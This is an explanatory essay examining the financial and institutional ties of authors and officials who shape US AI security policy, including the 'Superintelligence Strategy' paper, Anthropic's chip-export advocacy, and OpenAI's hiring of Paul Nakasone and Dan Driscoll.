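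Because of this framework, Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which a congressional commission had proposed a few months earlier. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, noted that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had also spoken that month of "a new Manhattan Project". They object that such a project assumes China would not try to stop something that could leave it permanently inferior or kill everyone. Hendrycks said in the podcast that China would find out about the project, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. He also thought China had come too close for the United States to count on a large lead.

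The argument depends on sabotage being easy. If the United States could hide or defend its project, China's threats would be empty and racing would look more attractive. Hendrycks thinks adequate security is years away. He told Frazier and colleagues that Chinese spies could follow almost everything at the leading American labs by breaking into Slack, the chat service their employees use.

### What each recommendation would mean for the authors

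The table sorts the main recommendations by their likely effect on the authors' companies as of March 2025 and on the AI industry.

| Recommendation | Business for the authors' companies | Restraint on the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Spy on rival AI projects and prepare cyberattacks against them | Little or none | Deters a rush to superintelligence |
| Set out clear steps of escalation | None | None |
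| Build data centers far from cities | None | Limits where companies can build |
| Make data centers more transparent to rivals | None | Exposes company secrets |
| Enforce export controls, track AI chips and add location features | None | Burdens chipmakers |
| Protect model weights from theft | Little or none | Raises developers' costs |
| Vet customers, block dangerous requests and test models | Possible testing work for Scale AI | Raises developers' costs |
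| Keep private the weights of models that could help make weapons of mass destruction | None | Restricts open-weight developers |
| Allow an intelligence recursion only slowly and under international supervision | None | Severe, for any company seeking superintelligence |
| Adopt AI-enabled weapons and secure military supply chains | Yes, for Schmidt's drone companies | None |
| Integrate AI into military command and control | Yes, for Scale AI | Requires meaningful human control |
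| Make advanced AI chips at home | Indirect, through a safer chip supply | None |
| Make immigration easier for AI scientists | Indirect, through easier hiring | None |
| Give AI agents legal duties of care, honesty and loyalty | None | Adds legal costs |
| Improve public decision-making and cushion the effects of automation | None | Little |

Only the two recommendations on military AI would directly bring the authors' companies substantial business. They take up less than a page of the main text, which is about 30 pages long. This suggests that the paper was not written mainly to sell drones to the Pentagon.

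But the authors' companies could also gain from some of the restraints. Scale AI had already worked with Hendrycks's center on evaluating models, so a testing requirement might have brought it customers. Schmidt could gain from domestic chipmaking through his other investments, and the Tech Transparency Project made a similar argument about the law that subsidized it.

It is unclear whether the authors stood to gain or lose financially from a Manhattan Project for AI. Such a huge government program would need data, software and contractors, some of which Scale AI could have supplied. But it could also have put the most valuable AI work under government control, which would worry investors in private companies. The authors preferred to spread research across government, companies and universities, which would allow private investment to continue.

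Schmidt's financial interests do not explain the restraints well. He had earlier opposed both early regulation and a pause in AI development, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* he endorsed chip tracking, legal duties for AI agents and limits on publishing the most dangerous models. He still supported open models in general. Nolan reports that in January 2025 Schmidt called for American investment in open-source AI to compete with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He may have changed his mind about regulation as AI improved, or accepted Hendrycks's proposals in order to work with him.

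### The Pentagon contract and Gizmodo's criticism

Scale AI won a Pentagon contract the week the paper came out. The company announced in *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), dated March 5, that it would lead the Defense Department's "flagship program" for using AI in military planning and operations. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, awarded the contract. An unnamed source put the deal at several million dollars, according to a report carried by NBC San Diego.

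Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that staff officers can spend hundreds of hours planning a large operation. They have to combine data on targets, troops, roads, ports and stockpiles, much of it stuck in old and incompatible computer systems. The Thunderforge project was supposed to take over many of these tasks, help draft plans and run war games of the alternatives. Scale AI and Microsoft would supply language models, and the weapons maker Anduril a system for sharing data. The first users would be the American commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

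This is very close to what Wang and his co-authors meant by integrating AI into command and control. The Pentagon chose Scale AI before or just as the paper appeared, so the contract can't have been a reward for it. But Wang must have known about the bid while he was working on a strategy that recommended buying what his company was bidding to supply.

Scale AI's announcement also differed in tone from the paper. It opened by claiming that the first nation to fully incorporate AI into military decisions would shape the history of the century, whereas Wang, as a co-author of the paper, wanted the United States to stop thinking about "winning the race to superintelligence". The two positions are compatible, because the paper opposes a race to superintelligence but supports competition in ordinary military AI, where Scale AI and Schmidt's drone companies did business.

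Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)* made the conflict of interest a main theme. It cited the Scale AI contract and White Stork, the original name of Schmidt's drone company. It accused the two men of "selling a vision" of AI as all-powerful and dangerous, so that governments would buy it from responsible people like them. Gizmodo was right to tell readers about both companies, which many other outlets did not do. The theory that the paper is a sales pitch explains the pages on military AI but not most of the others. A salesman has little reason to propose that rivals inspect data centers or that an international body supervise the most advanced research.

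### What the authors disclosed

The paper lists its authors without their employers and has no statement about funding or conflicts of interest. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, Lawfare and Fortune all introduced Wang as the chief executive of Scale AI and Schmidt as the former chief executive of Google. Wang's job title made his main tie clear, but Schmidt's best-known title was 14 years out of date and gave no indication of his drone company.

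Hendrycks also advised two AI companies for almost no pay. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported in November 2024 that he had become an adviser to Wang's company, Scale AI, for $12 a year. He was already advising Musk's company, xAI, for $1 a year, and said he had no equity in either. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) gives the same terms for his xAI role.

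An earlier tie had caused Hendrycks more trouble. In 2024 he helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety rules for advanced AI. Critics pointed out that the bill would have required audits and that he had invested in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing models. He promised to sell his stake and continue as an unpaid adviser. The governor vetoed the bill. It is strange that *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks later co-wrote, does not mention his post at Scale AI, since he already knew from experience how a private interest could damage a policy proposal.

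A dollar a year is unlikely to change anyone's opinions, but an adviser also gains access to a company's staff and research, and could lose it by criticizing the company too harshly. Hendrycks's center also depends on donors. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that over 90 percent of its money came through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz runs with his wife, Cari Tuna.

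The Center for AI Safety has since moved closer to the security agencies. Its advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, urged policymakers to carry out the strategy. In June 2026 the center hired Devin Kim, an engineer formerly at xAI and Scale AI, as its president, according to its *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). The center also opened an institute in Washington to help the Pentagon and intelligence agencies acquire, govern and use advanced AI. The institute's director, Isaac Harris, is a Navy veteran who advised the defense secretary on China and technology security. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, is a former acting secretary of commerce.

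Wang's interests changed soon after the paper. The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026) reports that Meta put $14 billion into Scale AI and that Wang now heads Meta Superintelligence Labs. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, describes the lab as a bet of more than $100 billion by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *Superintelligence Strategy* had counted large corporate efforts like this as AI Manhattan Projects already under way. Its proposed limits on intelligence recursion would have cost Scale AI very little, but they could be expensive for Meta.

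Wang has kept warning about the danger since he joined Meta. In November 2026 he called for the industry to rethink how it develops advanced systems, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). This general call commits Meta to much less than international supervision would. Still, he would have had little reason to repeat his 2025 warnings at Meta if they had been only a way to sell Scale AI's software.

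### Amodei and Pottinger on chip exports

Matt Pottinger, unlike Hendrycks or Wang, had worked on China policy in the White House. Two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), an op-ed addressed to the incoming administration. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and expected that the first countries to build such systems would gain a strategic advantage.

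Amodei and Pottinger wanted to close a loophole in the existing export controls that let Chinese shell companies set up data centers in countries still allowed to import American chips. They proposed that data centers in such countries get the chips only if they met security standards the United States could verify and promised not to help Chinese AI. They also wanted the government to track exported hardware and keep the largest data centers in the United States and its closest partners.

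Amodei and Pottinger responded to the usual objection that other countries would buy Chinese chips instead. They said that Huawei's best chips were much worse than Nvidia's and that China could barely meet its own demand. As evidence, they said there was no significant cluster of Huawei's AI chips outside China.

The chip proposals benefit Anthropic at Nvidia's expense. The op-ed also supports faster data center construction and more use of AI in the federal government and national defense, which would help Anthropic because it buys computing power and sells AI. Amodei and Pottinger gave only one sentence to a proposal that could have been inconvenient for Anthropic, which was for the government to assess the national security threats of AI systems, presumably including the company's own.

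Anthropic has held the same position since. In a later post about how AI might look in 2028, it called for still tighter controls and wrote that Chinese labs had nearly caught up through talent, loopholes in the controls and "distillation attacks" (training a model on the outputs of someone else's). Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, made access to advanced chips the main point of his Senate testimony in December 2025 (Chhabra, 2025). One would expect this consistency both from a belief in the argument and from a financial interest in it.

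Anthropic has said its policy work is driven by its mission to make AI benefit everyone and its wish to keep America's lead. But an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner accused the company of promoting AI regulation to keep out smaller competitors. That accusation fits chip controls less well, because they don't restrict American startups.

Pottinger supported a tougher policy toward China before Anthropic existed, so Amodei did not have to persuade him to support export controls. He reported from China as a journalist, and in Trump's first White House he helped shape a policy toward Beijing that included restrictions on Huawei. He left government in 2021, the year Anthropic's founders started the company. In 2024 he and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should try to win its competition with China rather than manage it.

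Amodei may well have influenced what Pottinger wrote about AI. The prediction for 2027 and the image of "a country of geniuses" in a data center come from Amodei, who had used the same image in an essay the year before. Both make the old argument for controls more urgent, because a lead of a few years matters much more if the decisive technology arrives within those years.

The Wall Street Journal disclosed the obvious tie in a note at the end of Amodei and Pottinger's article. It identified Amodei with Anthropic and its product, Claude, and Pottinger with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. Readers who reached the note could see that the head of an AI company was asking for limits on his competitors.

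### Kissinger and "Genesis"

Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser and secretary of state in the 1970s, wrote two books about AI with Schmidt. The second, *Genesis*, appeared in November 2024, a year after Kissinger died. Its third author, Craig Mundie, once ran research and strategy at Microsoft.

*Genesis* is much more philosophical than *Superintelligence Strategy*. It asks how AI will change science, politics and war, and whether people can keep their dignity and control when machines understand the world better than they do. It also raises concerns about a contest between nations to build the most powerful systems. Little in the book would help a company win a contract, although anyone who invests in AI benefits from a general belief that it will transform everything.

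Kissinger was worried about AI before he wrote either book. In a 2018 essay in The Atlantic, he warned that society was unprepared for it and called for a presidential commission to study it. But he was a historian and diplomat in his nineties, and he needed others to explain what the technology could do. Schmidt and Mundie knew a great deal about the technology, and both had spent their careers at companies that sold it.

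In return, Kissinger's name got his co-authors taken seriously by readers who might have dismissed a technology executive writing alone. Pottinger and Amodei made the same exchange. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks also brought a reputation for warning about AI, which could reassure readers who distrusted the industry. An official who learns about AI mainly from one executive may also learn that executive's view of which dangers are serious, without noticing that other experts disagree.

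### Arms-race claims and safety thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think that companies and AI safety organizations have used the idea of an arms race to weaken safety standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, their 2025 paper, starts from the risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody has to act. Society has to decide how much risk it will tolerate before engineers can establish whether a system is safe enough.

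Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr helped create modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, which he considered similar to the ordinary risks of life. He thought technologists in a democracy should measure the risks and leave decisions about them to the public and its representatives.

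No one has set comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the industry has substituted its own judgments, and that the supposed race with China lets it present fast adoption as worth the danger. They add that words such as "safety" and "red-teaming" have lost their strict engineering meanings. As a result, military systems could fail in combat or be easy for an enemy to hack, which would weaken the United States against China.

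*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, recommends that the armed forces integrate AI "carefully" and keep meaningful human control, but it does not specify how often such a system may fail. Scale AI's promise that its planning tools would always be under human oversight is not a measurable standard either, since an officer who has ten minutes to approve a plan written by a model is nominally overseeing it.

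It applies less well to the paper's treatment of superintelligence. The paper opposes racing because competitive pressure makes people accept too much risk, and it would allow an intelligence recursion only with a low tolerance for risk. It is strict about a technology that none of the authors' companies was selling in March 2025, and much vaguer about the military AI that two of those companies were selling. The authors' interests could explain the difference, but so could the fact that a failure of superintelligence might kill everyone, while a bad military plan would do more limited harm.

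The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that people who build AI systems know things that outsiders do not. In March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI was improving quickly "behind the scenes", especially at software engineering, and that the public had seen only part of it. Speaking as an adviser to a developer, he also said that safeguards against helping terrorists make biological weapons were fairly easy to add, and that testing for misuse took about a week. This was inconvenient for companies that complain about the burden of safety rules, and an outsider would have had trouble saying it with authority.

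Starr himself had a career in the nuclear industry, but Khlaaf and Myers West still regard his standards as a model. His division of labor suggests how to read these papers. Engineers at other companies can check Hendrycks's estimate of how long a test takes, because it is a technical claim. Elected officials should decide whether the Pentagon should accept a given rate of errors in an AI-written war plan, and Wang's experience at Scale AI gives him no special authority over that decision.

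## Paul Nakasone and OpenAI's recruitment of security officials

Paul Nakasone helps to govern an AI company, which is a closer tie than a co-author has. Until February 2024 he led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace. Four months later he joined OpenAI's board of directors. He has mostly discussed AI publicly in talks, so there is less written argument to examine than in Schmidt's case. But he gave a speech about AI as head of the NSA less than nine months before OpenAI appointed him, which allows a fairly clean comparison of his views before and after the appointment.

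### The appointment and OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI (2024) gave cybersecurity as its main reason for choosing Nakasone. The company wanted to protect the supercomputers that train its models, the models' weights and its customers' data. It also hoped he would help it learn how AI could detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. He joined the board's new Safety and Security Committee, which advises the full board on critical decisions across all OpenAI projects.

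OpenAI had other reasons to want a respected outsider that summer. Its board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and Nakasone was one of several directors who joined in the shake-up that followed. According to Roytburg (2024), in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*, the new committee replaced a safety team that OpenAI had disbanded after several of its leaders quit. Former employees, including Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's long-term safety work, accused OpenAI of putting speed ahead of safety.

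Nakasone's experience is relevant to only part of that accusation. Leike had worked on keeping very capable AI systems under human control, while Nakasone had spent his career keeping hostile governments out of computer networks. The two problems overlap when someone steals a model, but even perfect security would not prevent a company from releasing its models too soon.

Mark Warner, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Nakasone a "huge get" in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) and said nobody in the security community was more respected. He also mentioned Nakasone's knowledge of cybersecurity and election security, and his realism about China. The last of these matters a great deal to a company that wants Washington to see it as a national asset, though it has little to do with protecting servers.

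Nakasone is also the founding director of Vanderbilt University's national defense institute, a research professor of engineering and an adviser to the chancellor, according to the university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024). A conference or magazine can introduce him accurately by these posts without mentioning OpenAI, just as it can introduce Chhabra by his Hoover fellowship without naming his company.

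### What a director owes the company

American law requires directors to make informed decisions and to put the organization's interests ahead of their own. OpenAI's structure makes those interests harder than usual to identify. When Nakasone joined, a nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its directors owed their loyalty to that mission, not to investors.

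OpenAI has since reorganized into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the safety committee, it explained that the committee belongs to the Foundation's board but oversees practices in both organizations.

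Nakasone could formally vote against a profitable military contract because he thought it was bad for humanity. But directors who believe that OpenAI's success is good for humanity will seldom see a conflict between the mission and the business. Directors also have to keep the company's secrets, and by convention they raise their objections in the boardroom, so the public might never hear about it if Nakasone disliked one of OpenAI's contracts.

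OpenAI did not mention a fee, salary or shares when it announced Nakasone's appointment, and neither did Axios or Fortune in their coverage. American nonprofits must report directors' pay in their annual tax returns, so any fee from the nonprofit should appear there. Shares would matter more than a fee, because their value would rise with OpenAI's. Nakasone has a legal duty to OpenAI as a director, but without knowing whether he holds shares, readers can't be sure whether he also has a financial interest in it.

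### Snowden on surveillance

Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013 and now lives in Russia, responded to the appointment within a day. He told people never to trust OpenAI or its products. He wrote on X that there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board, and called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". Roytburg reports that Snowden had also complained in 2023 that OpenAI was "being rewarded for antisocial behavior" while keeping its models and training data secret.

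The worry behind Snowden's post is reasonable, because people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and an intelligence agency could learn a lot from those conversations. But Snowden offered no evidence that OpenAI planned to share them. OpenAI also had at least one other reason to appoint Nakasone, which was to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. An agency that wants a company's data can also seek a court order, whoever sits on the board.

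A more likely danger is that Nakasone's career has made him comfortable with government requests that another director would question. He has defended the intelligence agencies since he retired. At a conference in March 2026, two years after leaving the NSA, he said Americans tend to see government surveillance as bad and need to have "trust in us", by which he meant the NSA and the other agencies.

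Nakasone said in the same talk that surveillance using AI must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and presidential orders. This would not satisfy Snowden, because the government also said the programs he exposed were lawful. They disagree about whether those laws protect people well enough, and would do so even if Nakasone had never joined OpenAI.

### Responsible Statecraft on military contracts

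In *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door*, published by Responsible Statecraft, Stavroula Pabst argued that OpenAI was using public concern about AI safety to push through Nakasone's appointment, which would make military AI seem normal. Early in 2024 the company had quietly removed a ban on military uses from its website. It still prohibited using its products for weapons or surveillance, but Pabst doubted those rules would last, because a company that held back could lose valuable contracts to competitors.

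To show how valuable a market OpenAI could enter, Pabst cited a report from the Costs of War project, which found that American military and intelligence contracts with major technology companies had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion between 2019 and 2022. As with Schmidt's drone contract, these were maximums, and OpenAI was not yet a significant contractor.

Pabst was right about OpenAI's direction. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a deal worth up to $200 million to develop military uses of its models. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network.

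It is much less clear that Nakasone had anything to do with OpenAI's move into military work. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses months before he joined. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and xAI each received a Pentagon deal with the same $200 million maximum. None of those three companies had Nakasone on its board. His appointment looks more like a result of OpenAI's interest in government work than the cause of it, although he may have helped with later deals in ways that outsiders cannot see.

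### The threat of theft

OpenAI's stated reason for appointing Nakasone has become more convincing since 2024. Constantin, summarizing a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2026, describes a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian accused of stalking Palantir employees. The head of the intelligence firm Strider said foreign governments now target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people had applied for its jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so.

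The companies have responded with security measures similar to those in secret government facilities. OpenAI has turnstiles, separate zones for private and public meetings, and "tented spaces" that wall off parts of its offices. At Meta, even senior vice presidents need approval to visit the building that houses the superintelligence lab. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security worldwide.

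Few people outside government have defended a network against a determined foreign intelligence service, so a company that faces one has good reason to hire former officials. This is a stronger reason to hire Mahairas, who runs security every day, than to appoint Nakasone as a director. Directors attend meetings, ask questions and vote on many matters other than security, including which customers the company should serve.

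There is still a case for having a former NSA director on the board. Good security is expensive and annoys researchers, who like to share their work freely, and executives under pressure to release products will be tempted to put it off. Someone who has run the NSA can tell when executives are making excuses, and as a director can vote on board decisions, which an outside consultant could not do.

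### His statements before and after

Nakasone's main statements on AI from this period are talks and a short press statement. These had no author's note where he could have disclosed his interests, so his audience has depended on organizers and reporters to mention his ties to OpenAI.

| Date | Form | How he was introduced |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Talk at the National Press Club | Director of the NSA |
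| June 2024 | Statement in OpenAI's announcement | New OpenAI director |
| 2025 | Talk at GSX, a conference for security professionals | Former NSA and Cyber Command chief, in the opening of a trade report |
| March 2026 | Talk at an Aspen Institute conference | Former NSA chief and OpenAI director, in Axios' report |

In the 2023 talk, Nakasone announced that the NSA would open an AI Security Center. He said the United States led in AI but that this lead "should not be taken for granted", according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). He also said adversaries had used theft for decades. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as saying the center aimed to promote the secure development and adoption of AI in national security systems and the defense industry.

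Nakasone wanted the NSA to work with AI companies. The Washington Times (2023) reported his promise that the agency's AI Security Center would help industry understand and prevent threats to its intellectual property. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* adds that he thought the NSA's talent could help the country keep its competitive edge.

Before he had any tie to OpenAI, Nakasone had publicly taken most of the positions that would suit the company. He believed that foreign rivals wanted to steal American AI, that the armed forces should adopt AI, and that government and industry should work together. This is an example of the selection effect, because OpenAI chose a general who already agreed with it.

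Nakasone's views in 2023 may have reflected the NSA's interests, just as his later views may reflect OpenAI's, so the earlier views are not a perfectly neutral baseline. He was opening a new center that Congress would have to fund, which gave him a reason to describe the threat as serious.

Nakasone's 2025 talk continued the same themes. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Scope, Sophistication and Speed* (2025), he described AI as both an opportunity and a risk, because adversaries can use it to automate deception and exploit personal data. He also argued that companies could no longer treat physical security and cybersecurity as separate. The article's opening introduces him by his two government posts but omits his seat on OpenAI's board. George Washington University's profile page, *General Paul M. Nakasone (Ret.)*, lists the seat beside those posts. The article should have included it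 in the introduction, because security managers were hearing advice about AI from a director of a company that sells it.

AGI is the only subject on which Nakasone sounded different once he joined OpenAI. In the 2023 coverage, he discussed AI in general, as something to protect and use. When he joined OpenAI, he said he looked forward to helping ensure that AGI is "safe and beneficial to people around the world". This statement nearly repeats OpenAI's own mission, and new directors usually say such things. It gives no date for AGI and recommends no policy. Nakasone has advocated AI partnerships between companies and the government much more than he has made forecasts about AGI.

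### "Not a supply chain risk"

Since joining OpenAI's board, Nakasone has defended Anthropic, the company's main rival. In late February 2026, the Trump administration moved to blacklist Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that Altman announced OpenAI's agreement for classified systems the same Friday.

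The following Monday, Nakasone criticized the decision at the Aspen Institute's Crosscurrent conference in Sausalito, California. "This is not a supply chain risk," he said, according to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026). He warned that singling out one American company could destroy trust the Pentagon had spent decades building in Silicon Valley. "We need Anthropic. We need OpenAI," he said, adding that he wanted all companies that build large language models to partner with the government.

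Nakasone spoke out when silence would have helped OpenAI more against its competitors, so he was not simply saying whatever served the company. OpenAI had just signed the kind of deal that Anthropic was losing, and it stood to win more of Anthropic's government customers if the ban held. He also spoke while the outcome was still unsettled, before the Pentagon had sent Anthropic a formal notice. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported the official designation later that week in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*.

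But OpenAI also had a longer-term interest in opposing the blacklisting. A government that can blacklist one AI company in a dispute over contract terms can do it to another, and OpenAI had just become more dependent on the government as a customer. Nakasone proposed closer cooperation between the government and every large developer, including OpenAI. His remarks went against OpenAI's interest in beating Anthropic but fitted the industry's interest in a reliable relationship with the Pentagon.

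Many people with no seat on OpenAI's board took the same view. Three days after his talk, leaders from national security, business and technology objected in a letter to the heads of the armed services committees, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026) covered a panel with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who found the designation contradictory because the military had used Anthropic's tools in its operations against Iran. Nakasone could easily have reached his opinion as a former NSA director who had relied on technology companies, and he presented it as the view of a citizen "who served in government".

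Criticism of OpenAI's own contract would have been a better sign of independence, and there was plenty to discuss. Marx (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of OpenAI's robotics group, resigned over the deal. The day after Nakasone's talk, Altman told employees that they would have no say in how the Pentagon used the technology, even if they disapproved of a particular war. Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff* also notes that, after a backlash, OpenAI amended the agreement to state that it did not allow domestic surveillance.

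Axios does not report any comment from Nakasone on those terms. He said that lawmakers needed to think critically about how to monitor military uses of AI. Such monitoring could eventually restrict both OpenAI and the Pentagon, but he named no specific limit, so it is hard to say whether his proposal would harm the company's interests.

### Dan Driscoll and the defense business

OpenAI's next prominent recruit was Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary who had announced the large purchase of Schmidt's interceptor drones. He resigned in September 2026 and became OpenAI's senior counselor for national security modernization two months later.

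OpenAI created the post for Driscoll. It said he would advise its leaders and outside partners on how AI can strengthen national security, with a focus on American allies, and would help its teams understand what security institutions need. The last duty is commercially valuable because someone who has just run an army of nearly a million soldiers knows which problems its officers would pay to solve and why earlier suppliers failed.

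In *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, said former Army Secretary Driscoll's role at OpenAI could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. Lee saw the appointment as part of a trend in which OpenAI hires important officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with agencies. Driscoll did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

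Driscoll's record in office could raise concern that he favored OpenAI. He reduced bureaucracy for drone makers and pushed the Army to buy commercial software, which OpenAI sells, instead of paying for custom-built systems. That policy also helped hundreds of other suppliers, and many reformers had wanted it for years, so it is poor evidence that he was doing OpenAI a favor. Like Nakasone, he already held views that suited the company when it hired him.

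Driscoll's exit also makes it less convincing that OpenAI was simply buying access. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left after months of tension with Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who is unlikely to do him favors. He is still friends with Vice President JD Vance, a law school classmate, but his most useful contacts may be abroad. As Army secretary, he traveled around Europe to broker talks on ending the war in Ukraine, and OpenAI has since opened Daybreak, its cyber defense program, to Ukraine.

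Foreign sales also affect how OpenAI describes the threat. In the announcement, Altman described an opportunity to "spread the adoption of democratic AI". The phrase implies a contest with undemocratic AI, presumably China's, and presents an allied government's choice of software supplier as a choice of political side. Driscoll said that national security requirements were changing faster than at any time in 50 years. He may well believe this, but he said it in a press release for a company that sells tools for keeping up with those changes.

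OpenAI had been building this business for two years before it hired him. In December 2024 it agreed to combine its models with Anduril's data on drone threats. Responsible Statecraft, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anduril and Palantir were also recruiting OpenAI to join a group of companies that would bid jointly for military contracts. OpenAI was worth about $157 billion at the time, so even the full $200 million from its later Pentagon deal would have been small by comparison. The company probably values such contracts partly because they lead to larger ones, and because a government that relies on its models has a reason to treat it well.

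Former officials at OpenAI serve that business in different ways. Mahairas protects the company from spies. Sasha Baker speaks for OpenAI openly as its head of national security policy, according to Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Dean Ball's policy team, Strategic Futures, works on long-term governance, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. Readers should find it easiest to allow for Baker's and Ball's interests because their job titles include the company's name, while a retired general or a former Army secretary can more easily appear in public under an old title.

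The hiring could also influence people who still work in government. Federal cooling-off rules restrict some of what officials may do for a new employer, but they do not prevent this kind of influence. An Army official choosing between AI suppliers in 2027 will know that OpenAI created a senior job for Driscoll within two months of his resignation. The thought of a similar job could make OpenAI's bid look slightly better to that official, even if the company offered nothing.

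## Jake Sullivan, Robert O'Brien and private consulting

OpenAI announced that Driscoll works there, but a former official who becomes a consultant may never have to name a client publicly. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Robert O'Brien, Donald Trump's from 2019 to 2021, both now write about AI strategy while advising private clients. They disagree about whether the United States should restrict sales of AI chips to China. Sullivan's university names the one organization he consults for, a hedge fund. O'Brien chairs a consultancy that does not name its clients.

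### What Harvard discloses about Sullivan

Sullivan holds a professorship named after Henry Kissinger at the Harvard Kennedy School, which publishes its professors' main outside activities because they can raise questions about conflicts of interest. His page lists 14 organizations for the most recent reporting period. The only work it describes as consulting is for D.E. Shaw, the hedge fund in which Schmidt had a stake.

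Most of the other companies on the list invited Sullivan to speak, paid for his travel, or did both. They include the investment firm Citadel, the engineering company Siemens, the Norwegian power company Statkraft and the bank Morgan Stanley. Canada's defense industry association did both. The remaining entries are mainly university institutes and foreign policy groups. The list includes no frontier labs or chipmakers.

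The page lists no payment amounts. It doesn't describe what Sullivan does for D.E. Shaw, how much time he spends on it or when he started. Above the table is a general note that some activities may be paid, some unpaid and some done for expenses only, but the table doesn't show which are which. The page covers only activities, so it would not list any shares Sullivan owns.

Without a start date for Sullivan's consulting, it is hard to tell whether other publications left out a relevant tie. In January 2026 he published an essay on AI in Foreign Affairs, with a biography that mentioned his Harvard chair and his White House post but not D.E. Shaw. That was an omission if he was already consulting for the fund, but not if he started in February.

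### Kuttner's criticism

Robert Kuttner, a co-editor of the progressive magazine The American Prospect, wrote about Sullivan's consulting in March 2026. He asked the Kennedy School, Harvard's press office and Sullivan's assistant how much Sullivan earned from the university and from consulting. He also asked how much the hedge fund manager Ray Dalio had given to endow the professorship. All three declined to answer, and Kuttner called Harvard's policy "more of a tease than a disclosure".

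The best public indication of what D.E. Shaw pays former officials comes from the economist Larry Summers. Kuttner notes that Summers, when he was about to join the Obama White House, disclosed receiving $5.2 million from the fund for about a day's work a week. His pay is no guide to Sullivan's, since a former treasury secretary may be worth more to a hedge fund than a foreign policy expert.

Kuttner suspects that the fund is paying for access, because Sullivan could hold a very senior post in the next Democratic administration and a billionaire might pay now to have a future secretary of state take his calls. Kuttner also thinks that anyone who may return to government while being paid to advise major private players will find it hard not to hold back criticism a little.

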